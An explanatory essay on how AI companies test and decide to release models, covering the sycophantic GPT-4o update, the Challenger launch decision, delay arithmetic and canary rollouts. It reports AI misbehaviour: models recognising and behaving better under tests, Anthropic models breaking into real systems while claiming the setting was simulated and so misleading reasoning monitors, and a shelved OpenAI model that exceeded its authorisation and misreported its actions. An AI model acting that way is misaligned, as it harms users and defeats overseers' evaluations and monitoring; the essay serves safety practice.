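The expert testers were less happy. These experienced staff talk to each new model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing it as a risk in GPT-4o for some time.

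OpenAI then had to decide whether a few testers' impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

A larger user trial would probably not have helped. The trial measured whether people liked the model's answers, and training had just made the model better at giving answers people liked, so the fault counted as a success. If OpenAI had set an error budget based on thumbs-down ratings, the sycophantic version might have used up less of it than the version it replaced.

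OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a week or two to find out what was bothering the testers, although it described its choice as one between launching the update and withholding it. The researchers already studying emotional reliance could have helped write a test. A short delay would have had few drawbacks, because the company expected the update to be fairly subtle and so had not announced it in advance.

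After the release, staff watched early use and feedback for two days. By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025), a programmer who had found the first explanation rather thin, compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage, except that the bug was in the model's personality. This harm was unusually like an outage because it appeared suddenly, after one update, and many users could remember how the previous version had talked to them. If OpenAI had made the model a little more flattering in each of ten updates, people might have got used to it, and the company would have had no obvious version to go back to.

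The company changed several of its launch rules:

- It now has to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and problems with deception, invented facts, reliability or personality can block a release.
- It promised to block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials look good.
- It began adding tests for sycophancy to the launch process, and planned to let volunteers try some models early and give direct feedback.
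- It promised to explain the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

The rule about testers' impressions is probably the most important, since it directly addresses OpenAI's mistake. It is also the easiest to ignore, because OpenAI did not say how strong a tester's doubts have to be or who decides whether they are strong enough.

### Models that can recognise a test

GPT-4o passed its tests because they measured the wrong things. A model can also pass a well-designed test because it recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would.

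*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that all 12 models it examined could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. Shown one of each, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the strongest about 89%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or change its behavior if it does.

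The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly more often when they reasoned less about being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not, but its suspicions did not seem to affect outcomes systematically. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports effects that vary in size and direction. One of the studies it reviews, on openly available models, found small effects at most.

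A model that thinks it is in a simulation may also behave worse. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems after the company told them they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic at first largely accepted that the models had believed this, but later concluded that they had tended to misread the evidence in ways that let them carry on with the task. When it recreated one of the incidents, two newer models still took harmful actions about 30% of the time, but only after stating that the situation was simulated. Because the recreation was a simulation, Anthropic found it hard to know how worried to be.

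Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer believes there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model would pass 99% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the reviewer's estimate from 10% to about 2%. If a dangerous model can recognise the test and would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9%. A failure in that case would still raise it to just over 50%.

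Anthropic argued in its August 2026 Risk Report that models' awareness of tests only partly undermines its assessments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, replied that this awareness could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if a model was dangerously misaligned. The calculation supports his second point. The value of a pass depends on how often a dangerous model would pass, and a company can't learn that by studying models that are mostly well behaved.

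Apollo was similarly cautious about Astra, which mentioned being tested in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. When OpenAI left out the replayed coding tasks in which either model had written about being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness of being tested explains the whole improvement, but OpenAI could exclude only the tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion.

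### Looking beyond the tests

Incident records can reveal behaviour that tests have missed. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misconduct as severe as the break-ins. Its tests had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its permitted boundaries. The company has since added one. But a company can only record the incidents it finds, and Anthropic's first search missed the oldest one. A reviewer who is told that there have been no incidents should ask who searched for them and in which records.

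Monitoring real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the company's monitoring of customers' use of Astra as an extra layer of protection behind the model's training. However, monitoring may not reveal a harm until someone has suffered it.

Monitors can also miss serious incidents. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the past break-ins, those that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Some new ones that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the worst incident because they relied on the model's repeated claim that everything was simulated. Mowshowitz objects more basically that Anthropic says it would notice serious misbehaviour by its models, yet it noticed the break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look for them.

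Monitoring is more useful if the company has written down what it expects to see. OpenAI can rerun its measurements after a release and compare the results with its forecast. If a team's forecast for one kind of misbehaviour was off by a factor of 21, reviewers know to allow for a similar error next time.

A company could test for slow harms to individual users by keeping a randomly chosen group on the old model for six months and comparing how they fare with users of the new one. It would need the users' consent and would have to ask about their lives as well as their satisfaction with the product. The comparison could connect a gradual harm to a particular release, which ordinary monitoring seldom can. It would be much less useful for effects on society, because both groups read the same news and talk to each other.

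Expert judgement can cover harms that nobody knows how to measure yet. OpenAI's governance framework already bases decisions about capability thresholds on all the available evidence, including experts' attempts to break the model and the quality of the tests. The GPT-4o testers' unease was better evidence than the user ratings, but it was too vague to override them.

Before testers see any scores, a company could ask them to write down what they think is wrong with the model and what users would experience if they are right. Other staff could then investigate these predictions before the launch. After several launches, the company would also know which testers tend to be right. Without such a record, managers who want to release a model can easily dismiss a tester's doubts as subjective while treating their own confidence as expert judgement.

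Finally, a company can leave a wider margin for error. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. It also treats a model's performance in a single round of testing as a minimum, because users may find ways to get more out of the model.

The rule of three can be used to set a similar margin for misbehaviour. Suppose a company would tolerate at most 100 failures of a certain kind a day. If the model handled 100 million tasks a day, the company would need three million clean test tasks to be reasonably confident of staying within 100 failures. If it had only 54,000, it could start by limiting the model to about 1.8 million tasks a day and allow more as clean results from real use accumulated.

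This works only for failures that the company can detect and whose victims can recover. It also accounts only for sampling error. The company would need a further margin in case the test tasks were unlike real ones or the model behaved well because it recognised them as tests, and there is no agreed way to calculate that margin.

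## Making the release decision, and how sign-off becomes a formality

Even careful testing usually leaves some doubt about whether a model is safe, and someone has to decide whether to release it despite that doubt. A company needs a procedure for weighing the evidence fairly that still allows it to decide against release on the last day.

### From evidence to a decision

Several days before the decision, the company should first record the exact version of the model, its system prompt and its safeguards, along with every test result the decision will rely on. If engineers later change the model, prompt or safeguards, they have to work out which results the change could affect and repeat those tests. Otherwise the company may release a different product from the one the reviewers approved.

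Freezing also prevents people from repeating a failed test until the model passes. If a model has a 30% chance of passing a noisy test, it will pass at least once in three attempts about 66% of the time. But the freeze should apply only to favorable evidence, so that anyone who finds new evidence of danger can reopen the decision.

Some work will still be unfinished. Every open item needs a named owner, a due date and a consequence for missing it, such as switching off one of the model's tools. An item should stay open at release only if the company would notice a failure quickly and could reverse it. For example, the company can finish documentation a week after release, but it has to test a classifier for questions about biological weapons beforehand.

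Before the decision meeting, each reviewer writes down whether they would release the model and why. Reviewers do this separately, because people tend to soften an objection after hearing that the chief executive disagrees. The objections go unedited to the single decision-maker, who answers each one in writing. Where two people have to agree, as Anthropic's policy seems to require, the model should stay unreleased if they disagree. It should also stay unreleased if no decision has been made by the planned date.

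The decider can also choose something between release and refusal, such as releasing the model without internet access or to a few hundred customers.

The decider then records which evidence mattered most, why the objections didn't prevail, what the company expects to see in the first weeks, and what would make it withdraw the model. The decider has to do this before the release, because people remember their reasons differently once they know how a decision turned out.

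### What a week's delay is worth

Reviewers often ask for more time, and a simple rule can help the decider judge the request: delay pays when the expected harm it avoids is greater than its cost. Let *C* be the cost of the delay and *H* the size of the harm. Let *p* be the chance of the harm if the company releases the model now, and *q* the chance if it waits. Delay then pays when

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* − *q* > *C* / *H*

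Suppose a week's delay costs $100 million and the harm would cost $1 billion. The delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of harm by more than 10 percentage points, for example from 15% to below 5%. If the chance was only 8% to begin with, even eliminating it would not justify the delay. If the harm would cost $10 billion, the delay would only have to cut the chance by more than 1 percentage point.

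| Size of the harm | Cut in the chance of harm that justifies a $100 million week |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | More than 10 percentage points |
| $10 billion | More than 1 percentage point |
| $100 billion | More than 0.1 percentage points |
| $500 billion | More than 0.02 percentage points |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms near the bottom of the table. For a $500 billion harm, a week's delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of disaster by one in 5,000, but nobody can reliably estimate such a small change.

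Delaying a release reduces the risk only if somebody uses the time to test or fix the model. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and a 50% chance that such a fault would cause $10 billion of harm. If another week of testing would find the fault 80% of the time, and the company would then repair it, the week cuts the chance of harm from 2.5% to 0.5% and prevents $200 million of expected harm. If the model can recognise the test, so that testers would find the fault only 20% of the time, the week prevents $50 million of expected harm.

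Taken literally, the rule now favours skipping the test because the test is bad. But the expected harm from releasing the untested model is still $250 million, so the decider should also consider a better test, a more limited release or no release.

Pricing harm only in money ignores that the victims did not agree to the risk and that their deaths, unlike lost revenue, cannot be reversed. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that price, an accident that killed 50 people would count as $650 million of harm, and a $100 million delay would have to cut the chance of it by more than 15 percentage points to be worthwhile. Few people would accept a company running an extra 10% risk of killing 50 strangers to launch a week earlier.

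Whoever makes the decision should also count all of the harm, whoever suffers it, because the company pays for the delay while other people suffer most of the harm. If the company expected to pay for only a tenth of a $1 billion loss and counted only that share, waiting a week would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of harm by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible.

Delay also harms people outside the company. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that, given most people's beliefs and values, it is better to release models to the public, unless one considers only human misuse over the following weeks or months. Its concern is that extreme concentration of power could get worse if a company keeps its best model to itself. It tentatively suggests that Anthropic should have released its Claude Mythos model soon after training it. This is a good reason to consider internal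 and public use together. If a company delays a release for safety but gives its own staff unrestricted use of the model, it keeps many of the risks and denies everyone else the benefits.

### How refusal becomes impossible

A company can have this whole procedure on paper and still never refuse a release. The review usually becomes a formality through ordinary pressures, without anyone deciding that it should. Each pressure makes a refusal a little more disruptive or harder to justify.

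Sign-off can become a formality when a company announces the release date before the review. If customers, journalists and investors expect a model on Tuesday and a reviewer finds a problem on Monday, delaying the release would embarrass the company. Google plans for the possibility that a feature won't be ready for a conference speech. Sometimes a spare slide saying that the feature will arrive over the next few days is enough. An AI company could write two announcements before the review starts, one for a release and one for a delay, which would make refusal much less awkward.

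Sign-off also becomes a formality when reviewers are overloaded. People with 400 pages of test results and two days to read them will approve what they haven't examined, especially if the release will go ahead whether or not they finish. Google's launch engineers reduced their load partly by working with the owners of slow approval processes to make approval automatic in common cases. An AI company can do this for routine changes but not for a new frontier model, which needs more reviewers or a later release date. A rule that an unfinished review postpones the release gives managers a reason to provide enough reviewers.

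Adding signatures can make a review weaker. If five people each have a 50% chance of noticing a serious fault, and they work independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one will notice it. But each may read less carefully because four others are also signing. If that lowers each person's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one notices falls to 41%, which is lower than the 50% chance for one careful reviewer. Each signer can also blame the other four if the release goes badly.

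Conditional approval is attractive because it lets everyone agree. For example, reviewers approve a model on the condition that monitoring improves within 30 days, the company launches it, and the engineers who were going to improve the monitoring start on the next model. After a few such releases, staff learn that making a fix a condition of approval means giving up on it, so each open item needs an owner and a consequence if it isn't completed on time.

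The burden of proof can also reverse. Normally the developers have to show that a model is safe enough to release. As the release date approaches, managers may start asking the reviewers to prove that it is dangerous. Neither side can prove much about rare harms, so the side that has to provide the proof usually loses.

Finally, teams may avoid a review they find burdensome, as Google's engineers tended to do. The company's launch engineers tried to limit the bureaucracy, but small launches had still become notoriously hard by 2009. When honest teams relabel their work to escape review, the reviewers see only part of what the company releases.

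### The Challenger launch

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is the best-documented example of several of these causes working together. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. That June, the Rogers Commission, which President Reagan had appointed to investigate, traced the accident to a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had failed to hold back hot gas. It also called the decision to launch flawed.

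NASA had known about damage to the seals for years. In July 1985, after an especially worrying case, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, meaning it should not fly until they had dealt with the problem. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project there, waived the constraint for every flight that followed, including *Challenger*'s last. Senior managers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, told the commission they had not known about the constraint. Shortly before the launch, a problem-tracking record listed the seal problem as closed, although engineers were still working on it.

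The forecast for launch day was unusually cold. In a teleconference with NASA the evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching unless the seals were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. That flight had some of the worst gas leakage past the seals. Rubber stiffens in the cold, so the engineers feared the seals would close the gap too slowly as the booster ignited.

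NASA's managers objected strongly. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" His complaint was reasonable, because Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and its evidence was mixed, since a warm flight had also had leakage. That is a good argument for agreeing on criteria beforehand, but a poor one for launching in conditions far outside those of any earlier flight.

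Thiokol's managers asked for a short break to talk privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers. Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching, and Hardy asked for that recommendation in writing. A Thiokol vice president signed it and faxed it to NASA late that night.

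NASA had obtained the signature by rejecting the contractor's first answer, so the agreement was less independent than it looked. Boisjoly testified that the engineers were expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, the reverse of the usual practice in a flight review. Lund said much the same. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

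According to the commission, the higher-level NASA officials who had the final say did not know about Thiokol's first recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition, and would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the teleconference. A rule that written objections must reach the decision-maker unedited might have saved the crew.

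The evidence was also stronger than it looked that night. The engineers had mainly compared flights on which the seals were damaged, and in that group the effect of temperature was unclear. The commission added the flights without damage. Of 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, three had heat damage to the seals, while all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below did. The engineers could have made this comparison before the launch, but they had only a few hours to prepare their case. They might have made it if NASA had waited another day. NASA had already postponed this launch three times and scrubbed it once, so another delay would not have been unusual.

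Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers. This gap affects the arithmetic of delay, because a delay that is worthwhile at the engineers' figure may look absurd at the managers' figure. A company that uses such arithmetic should therefore record who supplied each probability and ask the people closest to the work for their own estimates.

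In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed part of the commission's account, arguing that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Over several years, engineers and managers had come to treat seal damage as normal, because each flight with damage had returned safely. If she is right, a company needs more than honest managers to prevent such decisions. It also needs people who will question what the organisation has learned to accept, and a limit on how often anyone can waive the same condition.

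The commission asked NASA to record its flight readiness reviews, to write a policy for imposing and removing launch constraints, and to have the crew's commander or a representative attend the review. The last recommendation brought in someone who would personally suffer from a bad decision. AI companies have no obvious equivalent, since most of the people at risk from a model are outside the company and unaware of the risk.

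### GPT-4o and Bing

The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks from GPT-4o into one week before launching the model that May. The newspaper's sources said the company invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2024 that the testers had nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. Its sources said executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference.

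OpenAI told the *Post* that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", although it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its Preparedness team said the company had completed the tests but was rethinking how it did them. The *Journal* also reported that a later analysis found the model to be more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In the system card it published that August, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness "medium", which still permitted release under its rules.

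If the reports are accurate, the testers could hardly have refused to sign off. The company had planned the celebration and set the date around a competitor's event, and anyone who asked for another week would have had to explain what was wrong with results that nobody had had time to check. The tests may still have been good enough, and no catastrophe followed.

In the other case, OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to examine powerful models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that in late 2022 Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine, which used an early version of GPT-4, in India without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests after reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

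Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that Bing had run small trials that mixed in results from an early version of the model. It said that the board had not reviewed these trials beforehand and had approved the technology later. Microsoft may well have considered the trials too small to count as a release. But for users in India, the model was already out, and Microsoft was using it before the board reviewed it.

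### OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra

Two refusals from the autumn of 2026 show that a frontier developer can still decide not to release a model. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a few hours after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October and had expected to use it in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool.

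Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether the model did only what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. The two faults are worse together than either is alone, because a person who relies on the model's report may not find out that it has exceeded its instructions.

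The comparison with the predecessor was probably useful, because behaving worse than a predecessor is a strong argument for refusing release, even though behaving better than GPT-5.6 Sol was a weak argument for releasing GPT-6 Astra. It is easy to apply a rule that a new model may not do worse than the last one on important safety tests, and the rule leaves managers little room to argue about what "safe enough" means.

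OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was expensive. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) notes that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson doubts some people's suspicion that the decision was a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about safety problems. Jackson approves of the decision but calls it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one making it, since its competitors might choose differently.

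AP described the decision as a delay, and in a sense it was. OpenAI said it would keep building on the same base model while it worked on the failings, and it launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the refusal. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the new model Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical risks, and High for AI self-improvement, meaning its ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI could therefore release a model with dangerous abilities as long as it considered the safeguards sufficient. It also tightened its safeguards against hacking and warned that they might interfere with some legitimate security work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

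OpenAI tested for the kind of behaviour that had caused the earlier model to fail. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which apparently concerns whether a model is honest about obstacles to its work.

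After a company rejects a model, a later one can pass because the developers fixed the fault, because they trained it to do well on the test, or because the company lowered the standard. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to see both models' results on the same tests, including at least one that nobody used in training, and the pass mark for each model. A company that rejects a model should publish its failing scores, even though there is no product release to accompany them.

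### Anthropic's three delays

In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays, but news reports disagreed about what the company had postponed. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a six-week delay to training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the release of the company's latest model was delayed by six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in general releases.

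Amodei's essay describes three separate decisions. One was to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. He writes that Anthropic delayed this stage for its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei says no incident prompted it.

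The other two decisions concern models that Anthropic had already trained. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it found were not yet good enough for more capable models. It also held back full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson quotes both passages, and neither mentions six weeks.

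The release pause is better designed because it ends when a safeguard improves. The pretraining delay has an end date, which can arrive before the work is finished. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. That commitment would mean more if Anthropic had published what it needs to achieve by then, and if someone other than the people waiting to start training had to confirm that it had done so.

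Along with the delays, the company is moving more staff to safety work. It had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that build its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. This makes the delay more credible, since extra weeks are of little use if the same few people have to do the safety work.

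One sceptical commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Amodei acknowledges that smaller experiments are continuing and will recover some of the lost time, though "far from all" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Outsiders would need Anthropic's original schedule to know how much time the company lost overall.

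The delay may have hurt the company less than it feared. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, because investors may have been reacting to something else, but it suggests that whoever decides on a release shouldn't assume caution will lower the share price.

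If a week of delay costs $100 million, an illustrative figure, six weeks would cost $600 million. To be worth that much in preventing a $1 billion harm, the delay would have to cut the chance of the harm by more than 60 percentage points, which is implausible. For a $100 billion harm, a cut of 0.6 points would be enough. Whether the decision was sensible therefore depends almost entirely on how bad the worst outcome could be, and Anthropic's leaders have long said it could be extremely bad.

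The leaders of both companies supported and announced the refusals. These cases are good evidence that a company can withstand the consequences of refusing, but weaker evidence that a reviewer could have forced the same result on a chief executive who wanted to launch.

### When a rival goes ahead

Competition makes this harder, because a company that waits may lose customers, staff and influence to competitors, and it can't be sure that they will wait too. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, six weeks after OpenAI's refusal and three weeks before announcing its own delays, though the timing may be a coincidence.

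Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices help a company recruit, so its rivals adopt them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

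Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, finds this unconvincing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety, and that its safety standard is still "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz grants that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says it does not always do so.

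The case for continuing despite the danger depends on a comparison between companies. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley, gave an example in which rapid development has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic does it, compared with 60% if any rival does. On those figures, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. But the company would be estimating its own trustworthiness, and its rivals can produce equally flattering figures about themselves. The comparison also leaves out the possibility that one company's delay makes it easier for another to wait.

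Several companies' safety policies allow their safeguards to depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's policy lets it weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. Anthropic's 2024 policy said it might lower its required safeguards in a similar situation because its models would add little to the danger. Its current policy still allows the company to make that argument, but requires extra approval. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

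These clauses are reasonable for misuse. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, withholding a new one prevents little misuse and deprives honest users of it. The argument is much weaker for a model's own unauthorised actions, because one company's agents breaking into a hospital's computers does not make another company's agents any safer. A policy could therefore allow the competitor clause for misuse and exclude it for loss of control.

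Even for misuse, the clause can excuse every company at once. If five companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that the other four create 80% of the danger. Companies can also take turns lowering their standards, each responding to a rival's last reduction. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would limit this, but it requires OpenAI to judge the rival's safeguards fairly. Many of those safeguards are secret, and a company under pressure to launch is likely to judge them harshly.

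A competitor clause should therefore require the company to identify the rival's model, show by testing that it gives the same dangerous help, and relax only the safeguard that this makes pointless. The company should restore the safeguard if the rival improves its own. Without these limits, the company can use an untested claim about a rival's model to overrule a reviewer's well-supported objections to its own model.

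The most direct way to reduce the pressure is to make rivals wait too, because a company loses much less by delaying if its competitors can't use the time to overtake it. Anthropic's choices give a rough idea of how much difference this makes. Amodei wants legislation to require every company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, while Anthropic, acting alone, has committed to an experimental 14 days.

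## Releasing in stages and reversing a release

Even after a careful review, a company will sometimes release something it should have held back. Software engineers expect such mistakes, so they release a new version to a few users first and keep a quick way to return to the old one.

### Canaries, flags and switches

A canary is a small part of a service that runs a new version for a limited time while the rest keeps running the old one. The name comes from the canaries miners carried because poisonous gas affected the birds sooner than it affected people. Engineers at Google may install a new version on a few machines in one data centre and watch it for a set period. If all looks well, they extend it to the whole data centre, watch again, and then install it everywhere. The installation tools typically check whether the new servers crash or malfunction, and restore the old version automatically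 if they do.

Feature flags do the same for individual features, usually limiting each one to 1–10% of users before everyone gets it. Google can't quickly replace an app on millions of phones, so its engineers may ship a new feature switched off. The app regularly fetches its settings from Google's servers, so the engineers can turn the feature on later and off again if it causes trouble.

Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If that version is released as a canary to 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate rises to only 1%, which is easy to miss on a graph of the whole service. Engineers therefore have to compare the new version directly with the old one. They also need measurements that would reveal a problem, but too many lead to repeated false alarms, and operators start to ignore the canary.

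The review before a release can be lighter if a faulty release can be reversed before it does much damage. Suppose engineers take an hour to reverse that faulty version. If it is running everywhere, it uses 12 of the roughly 40 minutes of downtime that a 99.9% target allows over 28 days, so the team can make three such mistakes in that time. In a 5% canary, it uses 36 seconds, so the team can make 67. Reviewers could therefore be wrong about 20 times as often for the same damage, which helps explain why Google let most changes behind feature flags skip its launch engineers.

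Canaries still miss many incidents. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that affect users.

### A canary for a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can first send 1% of tasks to the new model, called a canary release, and the rest to the old one. Suppose the service handles 100 million tasks a day, and the new model causes a serious harm once in every million. The canary will cause about one harm a day on average, but 37% of days will pass without any, so a first day without harm is weak evidence that the model is safe. The developer would have to wait three days for a 95% chance of at least one harm, and even then the harm might go undetected.

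If the company detects only one harm in ten, that wait becomes 30 days. The table compares a canary with a full release at this detection rate, assuming the company needs two days to find the cause and restore the old model.

| | Full release | 1% canary |
|---|---|---|
| Harms per day | 100 | 1 |
| Average wait until the first detection | 2.4 hours | 10 days |
| Average number of harms by then | 10 | 10 |
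| Further harms during the two-day response | 200 | 2 |

On average, then, the canary reduces the number of people harmed while the company responds, but not the number harmed before anyone notices. It also helps with harms that take a long time to surface, but only if the company waits long enough before expanding the release. If each harm took 60 days to surface, a canary held at 1% for that long would cause about 60 harms, compared with 6,000 in a full release. If the company expanded to everyone after one week with no reported harms, the total would be about 5,300.

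Anthropic was already using canaries in August 2025, when three technical faults made its Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that one fault began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers on 5 August. The fault affected a small share of traffic, much like a canary release, but the company did not open an investigation until late in the month. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

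Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Privacy is worth protecting, but it means a developer may need users' help to investigate a fault that a web company could find in its error logs.

Similarly, in spring 2026, three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, lowered the quality of its work, and the company took 34, 15 and 4 days to reverse or fix them. One change was an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong with it, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance on one evaluation. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and longer observation periods for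 changes that might make the model less capable.

All these faults made the product worse for paying users, who complained. A canary release is much less likely to reveal a harm that users enjoy, such as the flattery of the GPT-4o update, or a harm to other people.

### How far a release can be undone

A canary release is useful only if the developer can reverse it. The table sorts releases, and two kinds of loss, by how much the developer can still do afterwards.

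| What has happened | What the developer can still do | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| It hosts a model that few people rely on | Restore the old model within hours | Harm already done |
| It hosts a model that many people rely on | Restore the old model, but disrupt their work or lives | Harm already done, and users' reliance |
| It has published the weights | Publish a safer successor | Every copy already downloaded |
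| Someone has stolen the weights | Close the breach and warn others | Copies it may not know about |
| The model has passed on dangerous knowledge | Sometimes make the knowledge useless | What people have learned |

A company can withdraw a hosted model very quickly. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both to foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company switched the models off for everyone. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A company that might have to withdraw a model from one group of users needs to build a way to do so beforehand.

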